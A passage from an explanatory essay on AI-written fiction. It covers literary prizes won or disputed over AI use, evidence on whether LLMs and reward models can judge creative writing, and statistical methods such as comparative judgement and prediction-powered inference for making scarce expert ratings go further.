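| "30–70" | Valentin Kataev Literary Prize, 2025 | Wrote parts of a story that opens with the author's prompt |
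| *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!* | AlphaPolis Fantasy Novel Awards, 2025 | Generated a large majority of the text |

The AlphaPolis novel won both the Grand Prize and the readers' prize, so both a jury and the public liked it at full length, which studies of excerpts cannot show. But it was a popular web novel, and a literary jury might have used other standards. AlphaPolis later cancelled the printed edition and changed its rules.

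Nikkei announced on 30 November that the current edition of the Hoshi Award, with winners due in February, will be the last (*日経「星新一賞」今期で終了のお知らせ*, 2026). The organisers say the award has largely fulfilled its original role and do not give AI as a reason.

### Winners who deny using AI

In two of the best-known disputes of 2026, the writers deny using AI and the prizes have cleared them. In May, the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize for the Caribbean region with "The Serpent in the Grove". Readers on social media soon pointed to phrases they thought typical of AI. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that Pangram, an AI detector, classed Nazir's story and stories by two other writers as at least partly AI-made.

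Razmi Farook, the head of the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, replied that every shortlisted writer had personally stated that no AI was used. Another accused winner, Sharon Aruparayil, said her story "has had only human hands and eyes on it", according to The Independent's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize*. Farook (2026) explains in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* that the foundation does not run entries through detectors because the tools make mistakes and uploading unpublished stories raises problems of consent.

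The foundation interviewed the regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. Farook (2026) announced on 22 June, in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, that the foundation was satisfied none of them had used AI to write the stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, from 7,806 entries according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). The literary magazine Granta, which had published the winners since 2012, ended the partnership. The foundation has postponed the opening of the next prize to January 2027 while it reviews its rules, according to its statement in TheArtHubNg's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize suspends 2027 edition over 2026 AI issues* (2026).

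In October, The Atlantic reported that Pangram had flagged almost all of "The Blue Fighter", the story that had just won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reported that Kundizeza denied using AI and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil. He also rejected the suggestion that a change of style from his earlier work was suspicious, saying that writers improve and try new things.

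The Caine Prize confirmed the award on 11 November after a review that included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator also analysed the metadata of four drafts, which showed up to 27 hours of work. The review found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story. The Atlantic still defends its report, arguing in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), published on 5 December, that the public should know Pangram did not rate this story as fully human, because it gave that rating to all 25 previous winners.

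That argument has some force, but a detector that wrongly flagged one human story in ten would still clear 25 in a row about 7% of the time. Larger tests provide better evidence for Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies have found no false positives on writing by non-native English speakers. But a low error rate over many texts can't show whether one flagged story is among the rare mistakes. Checking more winners also makes at least one such mistake more likely.

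Drafts and interviews at least relate to how the story in question was made. They aren't proof either, since a timestamp shows when somebody worked on a file but not where each sentence came from. Both reviews found in the writers' favour, and nobody has published evidence of AI use beyond detector scores and readers' impressions of the style, so neither story should be counted as a prize-winning AI work.

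*C'était ça ou mourir*, by the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, won the 2026 Prix du Roman Fnac, but the Goncourt jury then removed it from its longlist after allegations of AI use. Yu reports that the publisher Boréal dropped Orélien in October, after an outside review reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of working documents. Boréal said it still didn't know how much AI had contributed. Orélien denies that a machine wrote any of the sentences but has acknowledged using AI for research, according to Dancey-Downs in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. Until someone establishes how much of the text came from AI, the prize provides little evidence of how well AI writes.

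The accusations may also reflect whose work gets checked. NPR notes that all the authors accused in this year's scandals were nonwhite, and the Caine Prize's chair, Ellah Wakatama, calls the pattern racism. Even a detector that treats every text alike would disproportionately flag African and Caribbean writers if people mainly ran it on their work.

### What a win shows

When AI work wins a prize, the win shows that one jury preferred it to the other entries under that prize's rules. Another jury might well have chosen a different entry. Still, if the AI did a substantial part of the writing, the win disproves the claim that no AI-assisted work can satisfy experienced judges.

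A prize win does not show how good AI writing usually is, because the failures behind it are rarely visible. Kamome Ashizawa's 2022 Hoshi prize is an exception. According to Yu, Ashizawa made 101 stories with AI in three weeks. Ashizawa wrote most of the winning story, but the other hundred were mostly machine-generated, so reading only the winner would have revealed very little about them.

A weak writer can look strong by submitting only the best of many drafts. Suppose a model's typical story is one standard deviation worse than the typical human entry to a prize, and quality varies equally in both groups. The best of 100 such stories would usually beat about 93% of the human entries, if the person submitting could pick it out. The Hoshi Award's one-entry rule limits how many stories a person can submit, but not how many they can generate and discard.

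The number of losing AI entries matters just as much, because one win among ten AI novels is impressive but one among ten thousand may not be. Most prizes have no reliable count, since entrants who used AI have a reason to hide it, and the Hoshi figures depend on what entrants disclosed or organisers recognised. Kejera adds that the first readers of a large prize must read hundreds of stories quickly, so they tend to favour those whose point is clear within a paragraph or two. Lay readers in the companion study praised AI excerpts for much the same quality, so a fast first round might let through more AI stories than a slow one.

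Organisers could learn far more by repeating the Jiangsu experiment with fifty AI stories instead of one, choosing them at random from a model's output, and publishing the judges' scores for all of them. Dancey-Downs reports that a new French prize for fiction written with AI, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, requires entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process. If entrants include their failed attempts, these submissions could show how many attempts went into each book.

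## Can AI models stand in for expert judges?

A jury could read fifty AI stories but not fifty thousand, so developers who want scores on that scale use one of three kinds of automatic judge.

The simplest AI judge is a prompted LLM. It requires no human ratings beforehand, so it judges by whatever standard it absorbed in training.

A reward model learns its standard from people's choices. A common version, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each work a score s and assumes that

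probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If two works have equal scores, the model predicts that people will be evenly split between them. A gap of 1 implies that 73% of people prefer the higher-scoring work, and a gap of 2 implies 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. The model can then score works that nobody has read, and those scores reflect the taste of the people who made the choices.

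The third kind of judge is a statistic calculated from the text. The Creativity Index, for example, measures how much of a text's wording already exists on the web. At length five, a word counts as new if no run of five or more words containing it appears in a huge collection of web pages. The index adds up the share of new words at every length from five to twelve. The index can't distinguish an original sentence from a garbled one, because shuffling the words of a dull story would make nearly every run of five words new.

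Text statistics also match human ratings poorly. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared seven statistics with 115 volunteers' ratings of 200 short stories. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, had weak negative correlations with almost every quality the volunteers rated. Each story had only about two ratings, which weakens all the correlations, but more ratings would be unlikely to make perplexity a good measure of creativity.

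### Matching magazines and Reddit users

Prompted LLMs have done best with poetry. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) adapted the Consensual Assessment Technique to use two models from 2024, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, as judges. The 90 poems came in equal numbers from *Poetry*, a leading magazine; magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem; and a beginners' forum where the poems had received no positive feedback. The models scored and ranked 15 poems at a time, and the researchers averaged the results over many sets.

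Claude's ranking for quality had a rank correlation of 0.87 with publication venue. Given how the researchers calculated it, at most 16 of the 90 poems were in the wrong third of the ranking. The researchers compare the 0.87 with 0.38 for lay judges in an earlier study, but that was the lay judges' best result, for novelty. On quality, the lay judges' correlation was −0.33, so they tended to prefer the forum poems to those from *Poetry*.

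Claude did much worse, at 0.57, when it classified poems one at a time. It put 47 of the 90 in the middle group, and one older version of GPT-4 put none in the bottom group. Ranking the poems against each other kept the models from calling so many of them average. But Claude's correlation for quality fell back to 0.57 when it ranked all 90 at once, perhaps because the list was too long for it to handle well.

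The study grouped its 90 poems by publication venue, which is not the same as expert opinion. No panel of poets rated the poems, and the study did not rank them within each group. The groups were also very far apart, which makes sorting much easier, and the models may have seen some of the published poems in training. The result shows that an LLM can do a rough first sort of poems, but not that it can choose between two good ones.

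*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used a different standard for stories, the preferences of Reddit users. On 2,480 pairs of stories, the best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with those preferences 73% of the time. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs reached 78%. In an online study, the trained models' rankings of new AI-generated stories also matched people's preferences more closely.

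This is good evidence that a model can learn a crowd's taste. But Reddit users are mostly lay readers, whose taste can differ from experts'. When models imitated famous authors without fine-tuning, lay readers leaned towards the AI's writing, while experts strongly preferred the human writing. Training a model with a reward model built on Reddit data could therefore make its stories less appealing to experts.

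*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses a third standard. It includes 263 pairs of AI-written texts, which eleven professional evaluators scored for creativity, style and emotional resonance after eight hours of training on a rubric. The Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) doesn't allow such training. The texts in each pair are matched for length, so an AI judge can't do well just by choosing the longer one. Because the standards differ so much, a score of 78% on one benchmark isn't necessarily better than 70% on another.

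### The Writing Quality Benchmark

The most revealing test is the Writing Quality Benchmark, which Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) introduced in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*. It combines five sets of paired texts, four judged by experts and one by the public. They also trained reward models on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and versions edited by trained writers, treating the edited version as better. The table shows how often each judge picked the right text, where chance is 50%.

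| Judge | Human vs AI | Human vs human | AI drafts and edits | Stories, mixed origins | Chatbot answers, judged by the public | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained reward model | 99.8% | 67.3% | 72.6% | 80.6% | 51.0% | 74.3% |
| Pangram (AI detector) | 100% | 47.3% | 56.5% | 72.6% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 85.4% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork (general reward model) | 90.3% | 34.0% | 54.2% | 68.1% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
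| GPT-4o with five examples | 39.5% | 67.3% | 40.3% | 68.8% | 55.5% | 54.3% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 68.7% | 39.8% | 67.4% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 47.3% | 39.2% | 54.9% | 57.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 47.7% | 37.8% | 56.2% | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Most of the prompted models scored close to chance on average, but they were not choosing at random. GPT-4o chose the AI text in more than nine out of ten human-AI pairs. The human text was apparently always the right answer in that set, since Pangram, which only detects AI writing, scored 100%. Reversing GPT-4o's verdicts would have given a score of 92.5%. In one of the paper's examples, a model chose its own version of a restaurant scene over the original by Annie Ernaux, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature.

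The human-AI pairs also make the trained model look better than it is. Without them, its lead over o3 shrinks from ten points to about four. The AI drafts and edits come from the same collection as the model's training data, and when those are excluded too, o3 leads by 71% to 66%. On pairs of human texts, the trained model did no better than o1 or GPT-4o with five examples. It seems to have learned mainly to recognise the habits of AI prose, which is a different skill from judging which of two good human passages is better. Recognising those habits would still be useful to a developer trying to remove them, and in an editing experiment professional writers mostly agreed with the model's choices.

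Chakrabarty and colleagues later retrained the model with an additional 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 by published graduate writing students, each scored 7.5. With short prompts, the retrained model gave award-winning authors a median score of 8.9 and various AI models medians between 4.8 and 6.6. Most of these authors were not in the training data, so the model had learned something general. But it may only have learned to tell human writing from AI writing, because the researchers gave the added human paragraphs high scores based on who wrote them.

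The bias towards AI text varies among prompted models. On the human-AI pairs, the score rose from 7.5% for GPT-4o to 67.7% for o3, which came out about a year later. Reasoning before answering doesn't seem to be enough to overcome the bias, since o1 and DeepSeek-R1 also do this and still usually chose the AI text. Models have improved a great deal since o3, but published tests of the newest ones as judges of fiction are hard to find.

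### Perfect scores for AI stories

Half of the stories that Tutone and colleagues used came from newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and half came from human writers on Reddit. The volunteers gave the AI stories an average of 3.27 out of 5 for creativity and the human stories 3.16, a gap that could easily be chance. The LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave all 100 AI stories 5 out of 5 on creativity, originality, value, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency.

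The researchers emphasise the judge's bias, as it rated AI stories higher on all 11 qualities they measured. On creativity, though, its gap of 0.10 points was no larger than the volunteers' gap, because it gave the human stories an average of 4.90. The lack of any spread in its scores is a bigger problem for someone choosing between AI drafts, since a judge that gives 100 stories the same score can't help them find the best one. Asking it to rank the stories might work better, as it did with the poems.

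On the human-written stories, the judge's scores had weak rank correlations with the volunteers' ratings, 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. However, each story had only two ratings, which limits how high these correlations could be. If one volunteer's ratings had a reliability of 0.2, a judge that reproduced the consensus score perfectly would correlate with the average of two at only about 0.58. The study shows that this judge was poor at grading these stories, but it tested only one judge, an open model from 2024, so its conclusion that LLM judges in general are "fundamentally unreliable" for this purpose is too broad.

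The judging was blind, so these results concern how AI text reads. A model judge can score AI text highly and still favor text that carries a human label. Suppose it gives a human story 6 and adds a point for the smooth style of an AI version, but subtracts 2 points whenever the text is labeled as machine-written. The AI version would then score 7 in a blind test but only 5 with the label.

| | Human story | AI story |
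|---|---|---|
| No labels | 6 | 7 |
| Correct labels | 6 | 5 |
| Swapped labels | 4 | 7 |

The judge prefers the AI story in a blind test and the human story when both are correctly labelled. People showed the same pattern in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment. A model could learn both preferences if its training made it favour AI-like prose and its training data contained many complaints about machine writing. Researchers can measure the two effects separately by showing the judge each text under both labels.

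### What "creative" means to a model

One theory is that models favor AI prose because the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant makes its writing more predictable and also teaches it to favor predictable writing. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. At each stage of training, the models wrote stories and judged pairs of stories written by the other family.

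The trained models' writing did become more predictable. As measured by an outside model, each word or word fragment in their stories was 7% to 9% less surprising than before training for OLMo-2, and 24% to 25% less for Zephyr. But when asked which of two stories was better, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as a percentage point. The study used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out growth of about 5 points on the pairs that differed most.

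The question "Which is more creative?" did cause problems. As a basic check, each judge compared stories with copies whose words were in random order. The table shows how often each judge chose the intact story.

| Judge | Asked which is more creative | Asked which is better |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 before assistant training | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2 at three later stages | 47–48% | 97–98% |
| Zephyr before assistant training | 88% | 97% |
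| Zephyr after imitating example answers | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr after training on preferences | 40% | 98% |

At one stage, Zephyr chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini suggest that it treated "creative" as merely "unusual". The other trained judges mostly chose whichever text came first. These were small models, and a leading model today would very probably pass. But anyone using an LLM judge can easily check by including a few scrambled stories among the real ones.

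Training also made the judges favour longer stories when asked about creativity, and made them more sensitive to the order of the two texts. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results cancels the effect of order. Length is harder to correct for because a longer story may be better, but comparing stories of similar length helps.

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six larger commercial models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge whether an idea is creative. On average, the models treated 17 as important. They rated novelty highest and put brand names, fashion and mass-market appeal near the bottom.

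This difference also showed in their ratings. The researchers had 1,195 people and the six models rate the creativity of products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, sometimes with an extra sentence about, for example, the brand or how fashionable the product was. The extra sentence raised people's ratings by an average of 0.18 points and the models' by 0.01. Whether this counts against the models depends on the purpose. A magazine that reads submissions anonymously wants judges who ignore an author's fame, but a company may want to know what customers will see as creative. The result also suggests a "written by a human" label might have little effect on these models, although none of the extra sentences were about AI authorship.

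### Why a panel of models can agree and be wrong

Averaging several models' ratings may not match human judgments any better than using the best single model. Lyu and colleagues had the same six models rate 1,103 ideas for solving workplace and environmental problems, and compared their ratings with the average rating from three trained human evaluators. The individual models' correlations with the human average ranged from 0.41 to 0.52, and the average of all six models correlated at 0.50.

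Averaging helped so little because the models mostly make the same errors. The Spearman-Brown formula assumes independent errors, but for a panel of models it is more realistic to write

model's score = human consensus + error shared by the models + the model's own error

Averaging shrinks only the last term. Suppose human consensus accounts for 30% of the variance in each model's scores. The table compares a panel of models with independent errors to a panel whose models share half of the error variance.

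| | Independent errors | Half the error shared |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Reliability of a ten-model panel | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| One model's correlation with human consensus | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ten models' correlation with human consensus | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Correlation for an unlimited number of models | 1.00 | 0.68 |

When the AI models on a panel make the same errors, they agree more often, so the panel looks more reliable even though it is less accurate. A developer who compared panels only by how often their models agreed would choose the worse one.

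The six models seem to have had this problem severely. If their ratings were about equally spread out, the small gain from averaging implies that two models' ratings correlated at about 0.8. The panel's reliability would then be about 0.96, far above the 0.70 that CAT studies require, even though its correlation with the human evaluators was only 0.50. If the models' errors had been independent and the human average free of error, its correlation with them would have been about 0.78. The students who rated the SciFaiku poems also agreed with one another but not with the poets.

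Running one model several times is even less useful, because it removes only the random variation between runs. Sawicki and colleagues found strong agreement between repeated runs of the same model, but this resembles one judge rescoring the same poems, not several judges agreeing. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recommends juries of different models to reduce the influence of any one model's biases. That should work for biases the models don't share, but adding another model won't help if they all favor polished AI prose.

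In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) found that giving an AI judge examples of human ratings generally improved its agreement with people, while combining several judgments did not bring similar benefits. This makes sense because examples can correct an error that all the models share.

### When may a model replace a person?

Experts often disagree with each other, so it would be unfair to reject a model just because it sometimes disagrees with them. Calderon and colleagues propose comparing the model with individual human judges. Their Alternative Annotator Test needs at least three people who have rated the same 50 to 100 works.

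The researcher sets aside one person's ratings and checks whether the model or that person comes closer to the others. Suppose two editors give a story 5 and 6, the third gives it 8 and the model gives it 6. The model wins on that story because it is closer to the first two editors. The researcher counts the wins over all the stories, with ties counting for both sides, and tests whether the model does at least as well as the third editor, with a small allowance for the model because it is cheaper. The researcher repeats this for each of the other editors, and the model passes if it meets this standard against at least half of the editors.

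When people disagree a lot, the test can pass a model whose scores contain no information about which story is better. Suppose each of three editors has a single-judge reliability of 0.3, and a model gives every story the same score, the average. If the editors' scores follow a bell curve, the model's score will be closer to two of the editors' scores than the third editor's score is on about 58% of the stories. With 100 stories and an allowance of ten percentage points, the model would usually pass.

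A newer version of the test, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem. It measures agreement within a human panel using Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one person's rating of each work with the model's and measures agreement again. By default, the model passes if disagreement, defined as one minus alpha, rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for chance. In the example with three editors, the useless model would raise disagreement from 0.70 to 0.85, an increase of 21%, and fail. The test also works when different people have rated different works, as often happens with large collections.

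Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 sets of text, images, audio and video, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and set. The number rose to 95 when they counted each model's best result from five prompting methods, but this gave each model five chances to pass. Success depended mainly on the task, so a model that has passed on one kind of work needs to be tested again on another.

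They advise using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The three magazine editors who scored five stories had an alpha of 0.16, which would be too low. Passing shows only that the model can replace one typical member of that panel. A single published poet's scores had a reliability of about 0.33, so a model that is only as good as one poet is much less useful than ten poets. A model can also pass even if its scores don't reflect the taste of a minority of the judges.

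Hou and colleagues applied the original test in *CreativityPrism*, a collection of creativity tasks for AI models, and report that all their LLM judges for subjective tasks passed. But they dropped measures on which the human raters agreed too little or the judge failed, and if one model failed as a judge, they tried another. For most tasks, the human raters were computer scientists, not creative professionals. For short stories, they used existing ratings by expert writers and kept five of the 14 tests in the Torrance Test of Creative Writing.

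### Can taste be put into a rubric?

A developer could try to correct a model's taste by writing down what experts look for, but this works only if words can convey the standard. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, tested how well models can pass a criterion to one another. One model labeled texts by following an instruction, such as to mark whether a joke ends with a surprise. A second model was given only the texts and labels and had to write an instruction that would produce the same labels. The researchers then applied both instructions to new texts and checked how well the labels matched.

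The study tested 14 models of different sizes on 1,270 criteria from creative writing, humour, peer review and other fields. On 321 criteria, the models did as well as they did on simple rules, such as whether a text contains a question mark. These criteria were often about local features, like the structure of a punchline. On another 884, including whether a story's invented world is coherent, performance was still improving as models became more capable. On the remaining 65, performance levelled off below the level reached on simple rules. Many of these depended on identity or on a social group, such as a community's in-jokes. GPT-5.6, a much stronger model, did not reach that level on any of the 65 either.

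Adding examples to the instructions hardly helped either. With four labelled examples, only four of 449 criteria improved clearly with both models, about as many as chance would produce. Examples have been found to help LLM judges when they came from people. Here, a model had labelled them, so they could not add any information about human taste that the model lacked.

People often agree on things that the models couldn't convey. Spangher and colleagues found studies of human agreement for 37 of the 65 difficult criteria, and people agreed at least moderately on 76% of those. For instance, trained annotators mostly agreed about whom a dark joke was aimed at, with a kappa of 0.72. Studies also existed for 679 criteria that models conveyed well or were getting better at, and people agreed poorly on 53% of those, including how many laughs a text gets.

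A criterion that one model can easily learn from another may still not match human taste, because the method rewards any rule that both models can apply consistently, including a wrong one. If one model applies the label "vivid" to any prose full of adjectives, another can learn that rule perfectly, and a rubric for vivid prose will reward adjectives.

A rubric may miss what matters even if every item in it works. An editor can agree that a story has a coherent world, a clear conflict and a satisfying ending, and still find it dull. Adding an item for dullness would help only if the model's ratings of dullness matched the editor's.

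A reward model avoids part of this difficulty because it learns from people's choices, which they don't have to explain. But it may instead learn a simpler pattern that correlates with those choices, such as whether a machine wrote the text.

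## How far can a few experts' judgments be stretched?

Rubrics and reward models can go wrong in ways that only good readers would notice, so developers still need expert judgments. The simplest way to reduce the number needed is to have each expert read only some of the works.

### Giving each judge only some of the works

In a planned missing data design, the researcher decides in advance which judge rates which works. Scores can mislead if harsh and generous judges rate different works. When Ines read only story A and Ruth only story D, both stories scored 6, although both editors preferred A.

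A researcher can correct for this if the judges score some of the same stories. Suppose Ruth and Ines both also read B, C and E, and Ruth scored those three 1.3 points higher on average. The researcher can then raise Ines's 6 for A to 7.3, which puts A above D. The correction is rough, because the gap over all five stories was 2 points. The overlaps must also connect all the judges. If Ruth and Omar read one half of the submissions and two other editors read the rest, the researcher can't tell whether the first half was better or its editors were more lenient.

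*Planning Missing Data Designs for Human Ratings in Creativity Research*, by Forthmann, Goecke and Beaty, explains how to plan a study in which each judge rates only some of the works. With four judges and three ratings per work, there are four possible trios of judges, and the researcher gives each trio a quarter of the works. Each judge then rates three quarters of the works, and any two judges share half. Before hiring judges, the researcher simulates the design, using earlier ratings to guess how much judges differ in severity and discrimination. If the simulated scores are not accurate enough, the researcher adds a fourth rating for some randomly chosen works.

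The example has 1,000 short ideas for using a box or a rope. The judges earn $10 an hour and rate 500 ideas an hour. Reliability in the last column is the square of the average correlation with the true scores.

| Ratings per idea | Cost | Total hours | Correlation with true scores | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four for every idea | $80 | 8.0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Four for 40% of ideas, three for the rest | $68 | 6.8 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
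| Four for about 20% of ideas, three for the rest | $62 | 6.2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The design with the fewest ratings cuts the total by 22% and still reaches the researchers' target correlation of 0.80. But the Spearman-Brown formula predicts almost the same loss of reliability for any panel that cuts its ratings by that much, so the reduction comes from accepting slightly less reliable scores. The design's main advantage is that no judge has to read everything. In the simulations, accuracy depended on the number of ratings per idea and hardly at all on how many judges shared the work. Ten editors who each read 30% of a magazine's submissions should therefore do about as well as three who read them all.

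These figures are averages over many simulated panels. The correlation had a standard deviation of about 0.1 across panels, so an unlucky choice of judges could easily give a correlation of 0.70 (a reliability of only 0.49) instead of 0.80.

Primi, Silvia and colleagues (2019), in *Applying many-facet Rasch modeling in the assessment of creativity*, tested the correction for severity on real ratings. Their model is simpler than judge response theory because it assumes that all judges discriminate equally well:

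log odds of a score of k instead of k − 1 = person's ability − task difficulty − judge's severity − difficulty of step k

In their larger data set, four judges had rated the ideas of 298 people on six tasks. The researchers deleted half or three quarters of the ratings and compared the resulting scores with those from the full data.

| Ratings kept | Correlation with full scores, uncorrected | Correlation with full scores, corrected | Median reliability |
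|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.99 | – | 0.90 |
| Half | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| A quarter | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Correcting for judges' severity made little difference when every judge had rated everything, but a large difference when different pairs of judges had rated different people. The 0.95 is somewhat inflated because the full scores include the ratings that were kept. The reliabilities are also for people's scores, each of which averaged about 74 ideas in the full data. A single idea's score would be much less reliable.

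The correction cannot remove a judge's random error or private taste. In a smaller data set, Primi and colleagues kept all three judges' ratings for 20 people and only one judge's ratings for the other 112. The resulting scores correlated at 0.74 with scores based on all the ratings, with or without the correction.

### Asking which of two works is better

Pairwise comparison avoids the problem of severity, because a harsh editor and a generous one can both say that A is better than B. Education researchers call the method comparative judgement and use it to grade essays. They turn the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which many reward models also use. The computer starts with rough scores and calculates how many wins they predict for each work. It raises the scores of works that won more often than predicted, lowers the scores of those that won less often, and repeats until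 the predicted wins match the actual ones.

A hundred works make 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs, but judges don't have to compare them all. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, the model predicts that 88% of judges would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reported a reliability of 0.97 after 23 teachers and examiners judged 564 geography essays with 3,519 comparisons, or 2.2% of the possible pairs. Pollitt had reported 0.96 for 1,000 pieces of children's writing after 8,161 comparisons.

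Other researchers recommend more comparisons than this. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, reanalysed 101 data sets and reviewed earlier advice. The table applies that advice to 100 works. Each comparison involves two works, so the number of comparisons is half the total number of appearances.

| Advice | Comparisons each work appears in | Total for 100 works |
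|---|---|---|
| Earlier analysis of 49 assessments, for a reliability of 0.70 | 10–14 | 500–700 |
| The same analysis, for a reliability of 0.90 | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, for a reliability of about 0.80 | 20 | 1,000 |
| A simulation study, for an accurate estimate of reliability | 41 | 2,050 |

Kinnear and colleagues also split the judges in each study into two random groups and compared the groups' scores. When one group's reported reliability was above 0.80, the two groups' scores correlated at more than 0.70 in 32 of 35 data sets. That is reassuring, but three quarters of their data came from education, where teachers share a curriculum. When members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream and pizza, reliability stayed below 0.80 even with more than 100 comparisons per sample. People judging short stories probably agree less than teachers judging geography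 essays but more than the public judging ice cream, so 20 comparisons per story may be too few. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, a simulation study, reports that the usual formula can overstate reliability when judges apply different standards.

Comparing stories in pairs may not save experts any time. A thousand comparisons of 100 stories require 2,000 readings, unless the judges remember the stories. Ten editors who each score every story need only 1,000 readings, and if a single editor's scores have a reliability of 0.3, the average of all ten has a reliability of 0.81.

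In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher found that comparisons saved time on 150 school English essays. Examiners took 3.5 minutes to compare two essays and about 7 minutes to mark one, so they judged essays about four times as fast by comparing them. But the markers were applying a detailed mark scheme. An editor who gives a story one overall score might be just as quick as one who compares two stories.

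Benton and Gallacher also tested whether comparing essays produces better judgments than marking them. They turned marks that 17 examiners had given the same essays into artificial comparisons, counting the essay with the higher mark as the winner. The resulting scores predicted pupils' other English results about as well as scores from real comparisons. The advantage of comparative judgement therefore seems to come from collecting many judgments and adjusting for differences between judges, which researchers can also do with ordinary scores. Researchers can often skip the statistical modelling too. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, found that raw scores were less reliable or valid than modelled ones in only about a fifth of cases.

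### Why adaptive pairing looks too reliable

Pollitt's very high figures came from adaptive pairing, in which a computer uses earlier results to choose the next pairs. In the geography study, the first round paired essays at random, the next two matched essays with the same number of wins, and later rounds matched essays with similar estimated scores. This is sensible because comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides little information.

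The trouble is that adaptive pairing can preserve the effects of luck. Suppose judges toss a coin for every comparison, so that the results contain no information about the essays. After four rounds, a few essays will have won every time. If the computer keeps pairing essays at random, later coin tosses will pull the lucky ones back towards the middle. But if it matches lucky essays with each other, one that wins half its remaining comparisons will keep its high score, because the model treats its opponents as strong. The scores stay spread out, and the usual formula counts that spread as real differences:

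reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores / variance of the scores)

In simulations, Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, obtained reliabilities above 0.8 from random data.

The 150 English essays show the same problem with real judges. Adaptive pairing gave a reported reliability of 0.97 and random pairing gave 0.72, each with about 14 comparisons per essay. When judges compared every pair in a subset of the essays, the adaptive figure fell to 0.84. That is still higher than 0.72, but Benton and Gallacher found that scores from random pairing predicted pupils' other English results slightly better. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), such concerns led one company, Digital Assess, to make its pairing less adaptive, and the largest platform, No More Marking, to stop investigating its own adaptive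 system. Anyone comparing AI drafts would be wise to pair them at random, with each draft appearing equally often.

### Correcting a cheap judge with an expert sample

A developer with thousands of AI stories can let an LLM judge score them all and have an expert check a random sample. Statisticians call one version of this prediction-powered inference. It adds the average error found in the sample to the cheap judge's overall average:

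corrected average = machine's average for all works + average of (expert score − machine score) in the sample

Suppose an LLM judge gives 2,000 stories an average score of 7.4. An editor reads 100 of them, chosen at random, and gives an average of 6.1, while the LLM judge's average for the same 100 is 7.5. The LLM judge overrates these stories by 1.4 points, so the corrected average for all 2,000 is 7.4 − 1.4 = 6.0. The editor's scores alone would give 6.1. The corrected average is slightly lower because the LLM judge's scores suggest that the sample was a little better than the rest.

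The corrected average is right on average even if the LLM judge is badly biased, because the sample measures the bias. The method saves more expert time when the LLM judge's scores correlate more strongly with the expert's. If the correlation is ρ, n expert readings can give an estimate as precise as up to n / (1 − ρ²) readings would without the LLM judge. This assumes that the developer weights the LLM judge's scores optimally and has far more of them than expert scores.

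| Correlation between machine and expert | What 100 expert readings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 110 |
| 0.55 | 143 |
| 0.80 | 278 |
| 0.90 | 526 |

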